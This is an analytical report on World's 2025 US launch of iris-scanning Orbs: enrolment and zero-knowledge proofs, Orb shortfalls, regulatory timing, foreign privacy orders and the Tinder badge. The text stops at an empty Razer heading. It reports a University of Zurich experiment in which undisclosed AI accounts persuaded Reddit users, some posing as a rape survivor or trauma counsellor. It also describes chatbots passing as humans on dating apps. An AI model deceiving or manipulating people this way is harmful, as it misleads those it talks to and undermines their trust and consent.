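# Alex Blania and the 2025 US launch of World: the timing, the Orbs and the platform partnerships

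## What World is and what it launched in San Francisco

World is an identity and payments project that photographs people's eyes so they can prove online that they are human. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, builds the phone software and the camera, a sphere called the Orb. Its chief executive is Alex Blania, whom Freethink's *How proof-of-human tech could save the internet* describes as a theoretical physicist. According to a short biography OpenAI posted on its forum, Blania led the development of the Orb. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the company's chairman. Blania, Altman and Max Novendstern started the project in 2019 and opened it to the public in July 2023 as Worldcoin, a name they shortened to World in October 2024.

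The idea behind World predates today's chatbots. *The Orb Will See You Now*, Perrigo's newsletter post about a TIME cover story on the company, traces it to Altman's premise in 2019 that AI would one day write and talk so well that nobody online could tell it from a person, and that the internet would then need something like a much stronger captcha. By 2025, Tools for Humanity's chief architect, Adrian Ludwig, could point to scammers who had used AI tools to sign up for class-action settlements and for financial aid at online community colleges, according to Axios' *Sam Altman-backed World comes to the U.S* (2025).

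World supplies what it calls "proof of human" (others say "proof of personhood"), which is evidence that an account belongs to a real and unique person, without revealing who that person is. Uniqueness matters as much as being real, because a test that only checked for a human would approve all ten thousand accounts run by one fraudster.

### Enrolling at an Orb

Enrolment takes a phone, an Orb and a few minutes. By World's description it runs as follows.

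1. The person installs World App, which creates a secret key on the phone, and holds a QR code from the app up to the Orb. The code links the scan to that phone.
2. The Orb photographs the face and both irises, and checks that a live person is standing there rather than a picture or a mask.
3. Software inside the Orb converts the fine pattern of the iris, which TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* describes as its "furrows and ciliary zones", into an iris code. This is a string of binary digits, 12,800 of them according to Birchall (2026), in *How to save the internet*.
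4. World compares the new code with the codes of everyone who has enrolled before.
5. The Orb signs and encrypts the photographs, sends them to the phone and deletes its own copy. World calls this arrangement Personal Custody, as Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, notes.
6. If the comparison finds no match, World activates a World ID, the credential that lives on the phone.

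World needs special hardware because it has to compare each new person with everyone already enrolled. A phone that unlocks by face only compares that face with its owner's, while World has to make millions of comparisons. To compare two iris codes, software counts the share of digits on which they differ. Codes from two different eyes differ on about half, as two series of coin tosses would, and two codes from the same eye differ on far fewer, so a threshold between those values separates a returning person from a new one. Any threshold produces some errors, and a false match becomes more likely as more people enroll. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is p and N people have enrolled, the system turns away an honest newcomer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is roughly N × p while that product is small. If p were one in a billion, a figure used here only for illustration,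 about one newcomer in eighty would fail with 12 million people enrolled. Well over half would fail with a billion enrolled, which is World's goal.

So the biometric has to contain a great deal of detail, and the camera has to capture it well. Irises contain more detail than faces, but an ordinary phone camera does not photograph them well enough. "We tried everything not to build a hardware device," Blania said at the US launch, according to Blockworks, a crypto news outlet.

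After deleting the photographs, World still needs iris data to compare with each newcomer's code. It splits each iris code into encrypted fragments, which separate organisations hold and compare jointly, so that none of them sees a whole code. This is much safer than one central database of iris data, but it still leaves a permanent trace of each iris. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that even a leak of derived or hashed iris data would raise the risk of identity theft, because an iris, unlike a password, cannot be reset.

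### What another service receives

Suppose a dating app needs to check whether a new account belongs to a real person who has no other account there. It requests a zero-knowledge proof from the user's phone. This is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else.

The phone holds the secret key from enrolment. World keeps a public list with one entry for each verified person, stored without a name as a scrambled value computed from that person's secret. The phone proves to an app that it holds a secret matching some entry on the list, without revealing which one. The same proof shows that the phone has correctly computed another number, called a nullifier, from the secret and the app's identifier. In the basic design, someone who tries to open a second account at the same app produces the same nullifier, and the app can refuse. The same secret yields a different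 nullifier at a different app, so the two companies cannot combine their records to find shared customers.

World has since reworked parts of this. *The New World ID*, an April 2026 press release from the Worldcoin Foundation, lists single-use nullifiers, support for several devices, and a way to replace or recover keys.

The app receives confirmation that a unique human enrolled at an Orb and that this person's credential is responding now, but it doesn't receive the person's name or age. Age checks need another kind of evidence because an iris doesn't show a date of birth. World has been adding such checks. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) covers software that applies zero-knowledge proofs to age and identity checks.

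The proof also doesn't establish good faith, since a swindler can get the same credential as anyone else. People can lend, sell or lose control of a World ID, and INSS lists covertly acquiring IDs from unknowing users among the ways a hostile state might gain access. Because a valid credential on a phone does not show who is holding the phone, World's later product for the video-call service Zoom compares the signed photograph from the Orb with a live selfie and the video on the call.

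Altman told the launch audience that people needed a way to know which content humans had made and which came from AI. World ID attaches to accounts rather than to content, so a verified human can still post machine-written text. World does not always treat this as misuse. WIRED's *Gazing Into Sam Altman’s Orb Now Proves You’re Human on Tinder* reports that in 2026 the company released tools that tie AI agents to a verified person's ID so that a limited number of bots can act for that person. World ID therefore offers less than Altman described. It links an account to one person and makes it hard for that person to pose as many people.

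### "At Last"

Tools for Humanity announced the US opening on the evening of 30 April 2025 at Fort Mason, a former army post on the San Francisco waterfront. Roy (2025) reports in *World launches in the US with iris scans* that the company called the event "At Last". Weiss (2025) recounts in *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return* that World had existed for nearly two years by then, but its founders had kept its cryptocurrency, WLD, out of the US because of regulatory concerns.

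Scanning would begin in six cities: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville and San Francisco. The Orbs would be in World's own shops, called World Spaces, and in stores run by the gaming company Razer. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman’s World Crypto Project Launches in US With Eye-Scanning Orbs* (2025) adds that Seattle, Orlando, San Diego and Las Vegas would follow, and that World would assemble Orbs in the Dallas suburb of Richardson, Texas. World announced its partners the same evening, including Match Group, for a Tinder pilot in Japan; Visa, for a debit card; the payments firm Stripe; and the prediction market Kalshi.

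Blania and Altman also showed a second device, the Orb Mini, planned for 2026. It looks like a smartphone, and former Apple designer Thomas Meyerhoff helped design it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that its main purpose was to verify more people and that its other uses were still unclear. Blockworks reported one possible use as a shop terminal that would take payment from a customer's World wallet after scanning their eyes.

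Heath reports in *Sam Altman’s eye-scanning project launches cryptocurrency in the US* that anyone who scanned at an Orb would receive 16 WLD, and that people in the US who had already registered with World App would get a "pioneer grant" of 150 WLD. WLD traded at about $1.06 to $1.08 that night, so the two payments were worth about $17 and $160. Residents of New York State could not get either. The price rose briefly on the news and then fell back. Torpey writes that by October 2026, WLD was about 95% below its all-time high.

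Two figures for World's size circulated at the launch, 26 million users and 12 million verified people. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* gives more exact numbers, with 26.1 million World IDs on 28 April, of which 12.35 million belonged to "unique humans". The other 13.75 million holders had set up an ID on their phones but never gone to an Orb. Only the smaller number counts for World's purpose, because an account without a scan proves nothing about who or what opened it.

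### How many Orbs, and by when

Blania said the Orbs "will really be everywhere," including gas stations and convenience stores, and promised that Americans would be able to verify within ten minutes wherever they were. The plan was to have 7,500 Orbs in the United States, but sources differ on the deadline. CoinDesk reported it as the end of 2025, by which time the project wanted 180 million Americans to have access to its network. Perrigo wrote "over the next 12 months", which runs to the spring of 2026. Some accounts gave 12 to 24 months.

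The 7,500 Orbs were a target, but other coverage made it sound as if they were already there. Heath wrote of more than 7,000 Orbs for the six cities and Razer's stores, and Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman’s Eye-Scanning Orb That Verifies Humanness Starts US Rollout*, of thousands available from 1 May. Shortly before the launch, World had 1,510 active Orbs worldwide, according to Protos' *World Network is still 988 million sign-ups short*. In June, Fortune (2025) still put the number in circulation at 1,500, with 12,000 more to come within a year. To reach its target, World had to place five times as many Orbs in the US as then existed worldwide.

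A fleet of 7,500 Orbs was large by World's standards but fairly small for the United States. If 180 million people were to have access, each Orb would serve 24,000 of them. In the eight months before the launch, World had verified about 705,000 people a month, or roughly 470 for each Orb it had at the end of that period. The rate per Orb was higher if the smaller fleet at the start is taken into account. At 470 a month each, 7,500 Orbs would verify about 42 million people a year. The full fleet could therefore plausibly have changed World's prospects, provided Americans used the Orbs at the rate people did elsewhere.

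The Orbs arrived later than planned. In July 2025 Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm, found that World was growing but had not reached the Orb production it was aiming for. In February 2026 Trevor Traina, the company's chief business officer, told TIME: "We acknowledge we have a problem. We've been Orb-constrained." TIME reported that the deadline for the 7,500 Orbs was May 2026 and that the company was looking at ways to verify people without an Orb. Two months later, in Benzinga's *Sam Altman-Founded World Network Bottlenecked By Nvidia Chips*, Traina blamed logistics as well as regulation. He said the devices use Nvidia processors, there were "only so many in the world", and the US was only starting to scale up.

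It is hard to say how many Orbs reached the United States, because Tools for Humanity does not seem to have published a US count for the end of 2025 or for late 2026. Nor does it seem to have published a count of Americans verified. Its headline numbers are worldwide totals. *World Expands Global Human Verification in 2025* (Crawford, 2026) cites nearly 38 million users from World's own review of the year, a figure that includes people who never used an Orb. In April 2026 the company told WIRED that 18 million people had verified.

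The number of people verified worldwide rose by a little under 6 million from late April 2025 to mid-April 2026, so the US launch must have brought in fewer than 6 million people in its first year. The true figure is presumably far lower, since World kept enrolling people in its older markets. Worldwide growth also slowed to about half a million people a month, from 705,000 a month before the launch. Most of the slowdown came after the first summer. Delphi Digital counted about 1.8 million new verifications between mid-May and late July and calculated that World would pass 18 million by the end of 2025 at that rate, but World didn't pass that total until the following spring.

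In January 2025, Blania set staff a goal of 30 million verifications by the end of the quarter and 100 million by the end of the year, according to *Tools for Humanity CEO Pushes ‘Mission-Only’ Culture as Orb Targets Lag*, a Particle.news digest of Business Insider's reporting. This is a second-hand account of an internal meeting, but later reports also suggest that World fell well short of what he wanted. In November 2025, *Sam Altman's eye-scanning Orb startup wants to hit a billion users* (Einbinder, 2025) put World less than 2% of the way to its goal of a billion users. In June 2026, *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* (Gil, 2026) reported job cuts at the company.

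The portable Orb Mini might have eased the shortage by scanning people where they already are. But World announced no new hardware at its April 2026 event, WIRED noted, and no report of the Mini shipping seems to have appeared by early December. The shortage still matters because proof of human still required a visit to an Orb when World opened a separate World ID app in more than 150 countries in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. World has started offering to set up Orbs in business clients' offices, according to its sales deck for the Zoom product, which Torpey quotes.

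## Why Blania brought World to the United States in 2025

Blania said at the launch-day press conference that many things had influenced the timing, Business Insider reported. He called the political environment "part of it" and the outlook for regulatory clarity "a big part". He also said the company took a conservative approach to regulators.

Two weeks later, on 15 May 2025, he was blunter when the tech talk show TBPN (2025) asked him why World had started abroad when so many people who understood the idea lived in San Francisco. He said Altman's involvement made everything the company did highly visible, while the Biden administration had offered "basically no regulatory clarity" on crypto and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) preferred enforcement. So the company had waited for "a clear path to regulatory clarity", which he thought now existed. In July he said in Bankless'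 *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025) that World would already have been "at scale" in the US if it had launched there two years earlier.

Blania had cited unclear US rules in July 2023, before a friendlier president took office. Weiss quotes a letter that he and Altman published that month, in which they hoped that "where the rules are less clear, such as in the U.S.," steps would follow so that more people could benefit. Adrian Ludwig, the company's chief architect, was vaguer at the launch. He said there were "very good reasons" for proving the product elsewhere first and that "some of them are related to regulatory changes". Altman told the audience that America should "lead innovation, not fight it off". The Financial Times reported both men's remarks, which are quoted here from PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Brings Iris-Scanning Company World to US*.

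When World opened in July 2023, it offered Orb scans in a few US cities, including New York, so the founders did not think US law barred them from photographing irises. But they gave the people scanned there no WLD, the token that was the main reason people enrolled.

### The legal risk in giving away WLD

A company that offers securities to the American public has to register the offering with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Under the Supreme Court's test in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), an arrangement is an "investment contract", and therefore a security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, argued that most crypto tokens met this test.

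World could argue that its users invested nothing, but the SEC had long treated some giveaways as sales, reasoning that the issuer got something valuable in return. In 1999 it brought cases against companies that gave "free" stock to people who registered on their websites. In March 2023 it sued the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun, partly over tokens his companies had distributed in exchange for promotional tasks. World got an iris scan from each user and a larger network, which could raise the value of the WLD that its investors and staff held.

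The "expectation of profits" part of the Howey test might have been awkward too. Blania described the plan on TBPN as launching a token "by giving ownership in it to eventually every human", wording the SEC could have used against World. World could have answered that WLD was a means of using the network and that nobody had promised a return. The SEC does not seem to have brought a case against World, so no court had to decide. But the risk of becoming the test case was reason enough for a company chaired by one of the best-known people in technology to wait.

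### What had changed by April 2025

Gensler resigned as Donald Trump took office, and the new administration dropped much of his programme within weeks. According to Weiss, the SEC abandoned cases against Coinbase, Kraken, Ripple, Uniswap and others. The Justice Department disbanded its crypto unit. Other companies drew the same conclusion as World. The exchange OKX announced its American relaunch in April, after a $504 million settlement with the Justice Department, and the crypto lender Nexo said two days before World's event that it would return.

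Almost all of this was a change in whom the government chose to sue, and the law that had worried World was still in force. Davis Polk, a law firm with a large crypto practice, sorted the reforms in 2025 by how long they were likely to last. Guidance and promises not to enforce come quickly, but the next administration can withdraw them just as quickly. Formal rules take longer and are harder to undo, and statutes are the most durable. World launched during the first stage, that of guidance and promises not to enforce. The day before Blania told TBPN that he saw a clear path, industry lawyers at a Toronto conference praised Trump's first months but still asked for regulatory clarity (Simon, 2025, *Crypto industry praises Trump, calls for market clarity*).

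The first federal crypto statute, the GENIUS Act, followed in July 2025. It covers payment stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value, so it does little for WLD, whose price floats. A plan that SEC chairman Paul Atkins announced at the end of that month was more relevant to World. He asked staff to propose exemptions for network rewards and "airdrops", which are free distributions of tokens. These exemptions would cover much of what World does, but the plan came three months after the launch and does not seem to have become a final rule by late 2026.

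The CLARITY Act, which would determine which tokens are securities, passed the House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate. It missed a target of 4 July 2026 because of disputes over ethics rules, decentralised finance and interest on stablecoins (Mathew, 2026, *CLARITY Act Stalls*). Accounts of a procedural vote in September conflict. The News International's *US Senate advances landmark crypto bill to set new digital asset boundaries* (2026) reports that the Senate voted to advance the bill, while Duprey (2026), in *CLARITY Act Fails Senate Test*, calls the vote the bill's "most serious setback of the year". Duprey wrote a day later and is probably more reliable on the result. Either way, the bill does not seem to have become law by early December.

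Blania's wording at the launch was therefore accurate, because he cited the *outlook* for clarity, and there was one. But the change that had already happened by 30 April was in the political environment, which he had called only "part of it". A New York Times reporter wrote more directly that the administration's crypto-friendly policies had "given it an opening", in an article that Visit in Rajasthan reposted as *Sam Altman's Start-Up Launches Eye-Scanning Crypto Orbs in the U.S*.

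### The expected flood of bots

Regulation kept World from launching in the United States earlier. Once it could launch, Blania was in a hurry because he expected AI agents, software that acts on its own, to overwhelm dating apps, games and social networks. He wanted a large verified population in place first.

His forecast of bot growth has circulated in two versions. TBPN Digest's *Alex Blania on Worldcoin's US launch* (2025), a machine-written summary of the May interview, says in its body that bot activity was then about 1% of what would exist within 24 months, which means roughly hundredfold growth from whatever level bots had reached. Its list of key points says bots would grow from 1% to over 90% of internet content in the same period. If human activity stayed constant, going from 1% to 90% would take almost 900-fold growth.

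He probably meant the hundredfold version. In April 2026 he used the same construction in StationLM's *Alex Blania on Proof of Human and Building World's Identity Network*, where he said current bots were "less than 1%" of what was coming in a year or two. He also makes predictions about AI's share of online activity, but more loosely. On Bankless he said that "way north of 99%" of internet activity would eventually be AI-driven, without giving a date, and that most of it would be welcome because agents would be running errands for people.

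Blania's evidence that the unwelcome part would matter was an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. Over about four months, ending in early 2025, they used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a mark called a delta to commenters who change their minds. Some of the AI comments were generic, while others were tailored to the poster's age, gender and politics, which a second model guessed from their posting history. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

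Blania told Bankless that such systems would "know everything" about their targets. The draft supports this part of his claim less than he suggested, since tailored comments did only slightly better than generic ones. It also measured individuals changing their minds on a forum devoted to that, which falls short of the digest's claim about shifting the opinion of "entire subreddits". The researchers did not tell users about the experiment, and some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so the work never went through peer review.

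The experiment is a decent reason to worry about AI persuasion but a weaker argument for World ID, because the researchers needed only a few accounts and a verified person can still post AI-written arguments.

The 24 months in Blania's growth forecast run until May 2027. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, says bot traffic passed human traffic in the first half of 2026, though he had originally predicted the end of 2027. He now thinks it could reach a thousand times human traffic within five years. So Blania was right about the direction, and the speed surprised others who watch the traffic. But the *2025 Bad Bot Report*, from the security firm Imperva, had already put automated traffic at 51% of the total for 2024, so the starting point depends heavily on who is counting. Traffic is also a poor measure of the fake accounts World is meant to stop. By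 Prince's estimate, an agent might visit 5,000 websites to research one question for one person, and none of those visits involves a fake account.

Another problem with the forecast is that it changed between May 2025 and April 2026. Hundredfold growth over two years, at a steady rate, means tenfold growth in the first year. If the May 2025 forecast had been on course in April 2026, bots would have been at nearly a tenth of their May 2027 level. Instead, Blania again put them at "less than 1%", this time of their level in a year or two. Either he now expected far more bots, or he expected them later.

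### New York and the state privacy laws

The federal government's new attitude to crypto did not bind the states. Since 2015, New York has required companies that store, transmit or exchange virtual currency for its residents to hold a special licence, which is the most likely reason World excluded New Yorkers from WLD at the launch. World does not seem to have lifted the exclusion since, so it has to recruit in the largest American city without its main incentive.

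The change at the SEC also did not affect biometric privacy, which in the US is mostly governed by state law. Three statutes matter most here.

- **Illinois.** The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 names iris scans explicitly. A company needs written consent before it collects one and has to publish a schedule for destroying it. Individuals can sue, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. A company that enrolled 100,000 people there without valid consent could owe $100 million even at the lower rate.
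- **Texas.** Only the attorney general can sue, but the penalty runs up to $25,000 per violation. Meta paid $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a case over face recognition. The law also sets a deadline for destroying biometric identifiers once the purpose for collecting them has expired.
- **Washington State.** A 2017 law requires notice and consent before a company adds biometric identifiers to a commercial database. A broader health-data law from 2023 also covers biometrics and lets individuals sue.

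Austin was one of the six launch cities, and Seattle was due to follow. No Illinois city was in either group, and World does not seem to have said why. How far state biometric privacy laws apply to World's system depends on whether an encrypted fragment of an iris code still counts as biometric data. If it does, the duty to destroy it is hard to reconcile with a system that has to keep a record of every iris indefinitely. European regulators had already faced that question.

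### Orders against World abroad

By the time World opened in San Francisco, authorities in several countries had restricted it, and a Kenyan court followed five days later.

| Authority | Date | Order | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish data protection agency | March 2024 | Stop collecting data for up to three months | Complaints about poor information, scans of minors and no way to withdraw consent |
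| Hong Kong privacy commissioner | May 2024 | Stop scanning irises and faces | Excessive collection; retention for up to ten years |
| Bavarian data protection office | December 2024 | Offer proper deletion and erase some earlier data | Insufficient legal basis for part of the processing |
| Brazilian data protection authority | January 2025 | Stop paying people for iris scans | Payment can distort free consent |
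| Kenyan High Court | May 2025 | Delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days | No adequate impact assessment; consent induced with tokens |

The Bavarian decision matters most in Europe because World's European base is in Bavaria and the data protection authority there leads oversight of the company for the whole EU.

This record is hard to reconcile with a conservative approach to regulators, unless the phrase refers only to American securities law. Blania said on Bankless that at the 2023 launch the company had no government-relations staff, only him and his general counsel, and that within two weeks "pretty much every regulator you could possibly think of" had written to them. He did not blame the regulators, saying he would have taken a look too if he had read that Sam Altman was putting eyeball-scanning orbs in big cities with crypto attached. He graded the company's operations,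 including its dealings with privacy regulators and governments, at "B to C". World waited for permission only in the United States, where a mistake might have ended the project, and launched elsewhere before explaining itself to regulators.

He also said in that July interview that the remaining inquiries would end well "pretty soon", but some did not. He had named Thailand as the place where World was spreading fastest, with each new user bringing in 1.7 or 1.8 more. In November 2025 the Thai authorities told World to stop collecting iris data there and delete what it had gathered from about 1.2 million people.

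### Consent, payment and permanence

Of the objections to World, Blania's own figures most support the one about payment. Brazil's regulator reasoned that people who need money cannot freely consent to a scan they are paid for, and the Kenyan court took a similar view. When the hosts of Bankless asked how many people enrolled for the incentive, Blania answered "more than 50%, I would say", and expected that to continue for about another year. He explained that the plan had always been for the token to attract people until there were enough useful places to show a World ID. This is a sensible way to start a network, since a credential that nobody accepts is worthless to its first holders. But it also means that in the early years most people hand over an iris code for reasons that have little to do with wanting proof of human. The objection still applies in the US but is weaker there, because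 a grant worth a few dozen dollars puts less pressure on a software engineer in San Francisco than on someone poor in Nairobi.

Blania usually answers general privacy concerns by saying that World reveals less than the alternatives. A week before the launch, he told a conference of privacy professionals that a person using a World ID is "fully anonymous to the platform" and also anonymous between platforms, according to IAPP, which ran the event. Altman told the same audience that people needed time to get comfortable with new technology. Biometric Update's *World puzzled by lack of public trust in massive technology corporations* critically summarized their message as a promise that people will stop worrying once everyone has joined.

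The anonymity claim is a good answer to the fear that Tinder or Reddit will learn who somebody is. Anonymous verification also compares well with showing a passport to every website, which Blania thinks would be terrible for free speech. When Bankless pressed him on what an intelligence agency could get, he said Tools for Humanity could hand over a user's public transactions and records of app use, but not their biometrics or where they had used their World ID.

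When Altman first presented the project, Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by US intelligence, replied, "Don't catalogue eyeballs." When Fortune (2026) asked about trust, Trevor Traina, the chief business officer, objected to the word "scan" and said the Orb takes a photo "which is then destroyed". Destroying the photo does not answer the worry about permanence, because Snowden objected to the catalogue, and encrypted fragments of each iris code remain. In July 2025 four parties held these fragments, including the University of California, Berkeley, the German university FAU and the crypto engineering firm Nethermind. The protection depends on enough of them refusing to combine their fragments, which is presumably why Blania wants fifty parties rather than four.

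After the Bavarian order, Damien Kieran, then the company's chief privacy officer, argued that World had already deleted the older iris codes and that the fragments it now used were anonymous. World appealed, asking the courts to decide whether such techniques count as anonymisation under EU law. European privacy law, including the right to erasure, does not cover anonymous data. If the fragments are personal data, people can demand their deletion, and someone whose fragments have been deleted can go back to an Orb and enrol as a new person.

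## How Tinder and Razer use World ID

Blania's plan needs services that accept World IDs, and the best-known one at the San Francisco launch was Match Group's dating app Tinder. Although the event marked World's arrival in the United States, the Tinder deal covered only a pilot in Japan. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder to pilot biometric ID verification in Japan* said it was unclear whether other regions would follow. TBPN Digest also listed Hinge, another Match Group app, among the integrations Blania discussed that May, but that integration does not seem to have happened. Americans who verified at an Orb therefore could not use their World IDs on Tinder for the first year.

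### Age and humanness

The pilot checked both that a user was an adult and that the user was a real and unique person. These checks are easy to confuse, but an Orb scan performs only the second.

In Japan, the compulsory check is the age check, which local law requires before people can use features such as messaging. Japanese users can submit a document to Tinder or go through World App. Tinder tells them that both methods require a government-issued ID, although its label for the second, "World ID (and/or Orb verification)", suggests that a scan might be enough.

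World App gets the age from that ID, as follows.

1. The user installs World App and registers.
2. The phone reads the chip in the user's passport or, in Japan, in the My Number Card, the national identity card.
3. The app encrypts the government-signed data and stores it on the phone.
4. When Tinder asks about age, the phone answers yes or no with a zero-knowledge proof, and Tinder never sees the date of birth.

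Biometric Update's *World positions World App as a ZKP-based age verification solution* describes the passport version, and Japan's Digital Agency lists World App among its examples of age checks with the My Number Card. None of the steps involves an Orb. In an announcement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Credentials Extends Coverage to Latin America, Southeast Asian Countries*, World says people can add an ID whether or not they have had an Orb scan. A Japanese user can therefore pass the age check without seeing an Orb, and a scan alone is not enough to pass it.

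World's privacy argument is strongest in Japan, where Tinder users have to prove their age. If they give their proof-of-age document to Tinder, the company may keep it, or information about it, for up to 90 days. With World App, the document's contents stay on the phone. But Biometric Update noted that the makers of other age-check tools built on zero-knowledge proofs promise the same thing.

Only the profile badge requires an Orb. According to Tinder's help page *World ID for age verification*, the user first completes a scan and then connects their Tinder account to World App. Tinder then adds a "Humanness Badge" to the profile.

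### From the Japanese pilot to the 2026 badge

In April 2026, World and Tinder extended the badge beyond Japan. Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* described the release as worldwide, but the Worldcoin Foundation said it covered "select markets", including Japan and the United States.

For a limited time, people who linked an Orb-verified World ID also got five free Boosts, which Tinder normally sells. Each Boost shows a profile up to ten times as often as usual for half an hour. Blania had said that WLD would attract people until there were enough useful places to show a World ID. Tinder was supposed to be one of those places, but it also offered a reward for signing up, which suggests the companies doubted that the badge alone would get many people to an Orb.

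Neither company seems to have published how many users linked a World ID during the year of testing in Japan, or whether those who did got more matches or fewer complaints. World promises "higher-quality connections" in its release but gives no data. The closest figure comes from Medirom, a Japanese company with Orbs in its wellness salons, which has counted more than 10,000 verifications there, according to Biometric Update's *World ID coming to blockchain gaming*. Mobile ID World says much of the pilot's enrolment came through Medirom's sites, but the salons' total includes everyone scanned there for any reason, so it doesn't show how many were Tinder users.

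When the badge launched in the United States, few people there could get one. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* repeats a Wall Street Journal figure from March 2026 of roughly 1.1 million World ID users in North America, well under 1% of the population. Some of those users live outside the United States or enrolled before the US launch, so the figure is an upper limit on how many users the launch added in its first year, and a much tighter one than the worldwide totals.

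### Tinder's own check

While the World ID pilot was running, Tinder introduced its own compulsory check, Face Check. By October 2025, all new users in California and seven countries, including Colombia, Canada, Australia and India, had to pass it, according to Match Group's *Tinder to Expand Facial Verification Feature Across the U.S* (2025). The company planned to add more US states. A new user takes a short video selfie in the app, and software checks that a live person is in front of the camera, that the face matches the profile photos, and that the same face isn't used on other accounts.

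| | Age check through World App | World ID badge | Face Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The user is old enough | The user is a real person with one World ID | The user is live, matches the photos and has no other account |
| What the user needs | A passport or My Number Card | A visit to an Orb | A phone camera |
| Is it compulsory? | In Japan users must pass an age check, but can choose another method | No | Yes, for new users in some markets |
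| What Tinder gets | Yes or no | Proof that a unique person is behind the account | An encrypted face map and face vector, which it keeps |

Unlike the World ID pilot, Face Check came with published results. Match Group reported that users' exposure to potential bad actors fell by over 60% and reports of bad actors by over 40%. These are the company's own early figures, and it attributes them to Face Check "coupled with other recent safety initiatives", so Face Check's own effect could be much smaller. They are still better evidence than any available for the badge. Yoel Roth, who runs trust and safety at Match Group, called Face Check "perhaps the most measurably impactful" feature of its kind in his 15-year career. In InsideHook's *Does the Future of Dating Apps Involve Retinal Scans?*, he described World ID as "a natural next step".

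Mobile ID World calls the two checks complementary, with Face Check matching a person to their photos and the badge showing that they are a unique human. The two overlap, though, because Face Check also looks for duplicates. The badge relies on irises, which are better than faces for telling millions of people apart, and a World ID also works outside Tinder. An Orb should also be harder to fool than a selfie check, because a fraudster may be able to feed synthetic video to a check that runs on their own phone. Blania argues that AI will eventually defeat phone cameras altogether. But Tinder's description of the badge doesn't suggest that it compares the Orb's photograph with the profile pictures, so a verified person could apparently post somebody else's photos.

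World ID also protects privacy less on Tinder than it would on its own, because new users in California have to give Tinder a face scan and the World ID badge does not seem to exempt them.

### An operator with 1,000 fake profiles

How much a badge helps depends mostly on whether the app requires it. Suppose a dating app has 100,000 real users in a city, and a fraudster adds 1,000 fake profiles that chat with people and eventually ask for money. These numbers, and the prices below, are invented.

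If 1% of genuine users have an optional badge, a generous estimate for North America in 2026, the fraudster can ignore it. Before the badge existed, 1,000 of the 101,000 profiles were fake, or 0.99%. Once 1,000 genuine users have badges, 1,000 of the 100,000 profiles without one are fake, or 1.00%, so users learn almost nothing from a missing badge. Someone who talks only to badge holders avoids nearly all the fakes, but also 99% of the real people. If 90% of genuine users had badges, 9% of the profiles without one would be fake, and people would have a reason to be wary of them. The fraudster can also scan their own eyes, put a badge on one of the 1,000 fake profiles and collect the Boosts.

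If the app requires a badge and accepts each World ID for only one account, the fraudster can verify only one profile with their own eyes. Each of the other 999 needs a different person who has been to an Orb. If each person rents out a credential for $30, the fraudster pays about $30,000 to start. The app can also enforce its bans more easily, because a banned user can easily get a new email address but not a second World ID. If it bans half the profiles every month, the fraudster has to find another 500 people and pay another $15,000 each month.

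That would stop a spammer who earns a few cents from each profile, but it might not stop a romance scammer, who can take thousands of dollars from one victim. A compulsory badge would therefore mostly remove the cheap, high-volume fakes and leave some of the most harmful ones. It would also shut out 99,000 of the city's 100,000 genuine users until they found an Orb, which is reason enough for large dating apps not to require the badge yet.

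Under Face Check, the fraudster needs 1,000 different faces that pass as live and match the photos. That is hard today, and Tinder can require the check of every user because they all have phones already. Passing the check will get easier for fraudsters if Blania is right about synthetic video. His case for the Orb on Tinder depends on that forecast, since Face Check appears to be working now.

Rented credentials are a realistic worry. According to a headline in DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*, "hustlers who exploited the homeless" had gamed Worldcoin's scanning stations. World says users set up the Tinder badge once, so a person who rents out a credential may only have to help once. Face Check could prevent some of this if Tinder compared its selfie with the Orb's photograph, but neither company seems to have announced that.

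### When the verified person uses AI

A verified user can deceive people by letting a chatbot write their messages, so a fraudster doesn't need to rent a credential, and other users would probably not notice. ThePrint's *AI Tinder fakes need a fix, blockchain IDs can help* cites an evaluation in which 73% of respondents mistook an AI model for a person after a five-minute conversation, and adds that newer systems fool people on dating apps for longer.

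In TBPN Digest's account of the May 2025 interview, Blania was relaxed about people using AI writing tools while dating and expected humans to work this way in general, but he worried about one person running thousands of AI accounts. He proposed letting a verified person authorise one agent to act for them, but not thousands with the same credential. World has since built part of this in its AgentKit software, which lets a service confirm that a verified person authorised an agent's purchase or booking.

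Limiting each person to one agent would not stop that agent from holding hundreds of conversations at once from a single account. To prevent that, a dating app would have to limit how many people each user can contact. World ID would make such a limit easier to enforce, because users could no longer get around it by opening more accounts. The login company Okta is planning something similar for AI agents, with World ID as one way to count their traffic per human. But the service still has to choose the limit, and a strict one would annoy genuine users too.

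Blania's position also does not account for the person receiving the messages. Someone who picks a badge holder to avoid talking to a machine may end up talking to one anyway, with World's approval. Tinder describes the badge as an indicator that users are real, which is accurate for the account holder, but users could easily assume it covers the messages as well.

### Razer

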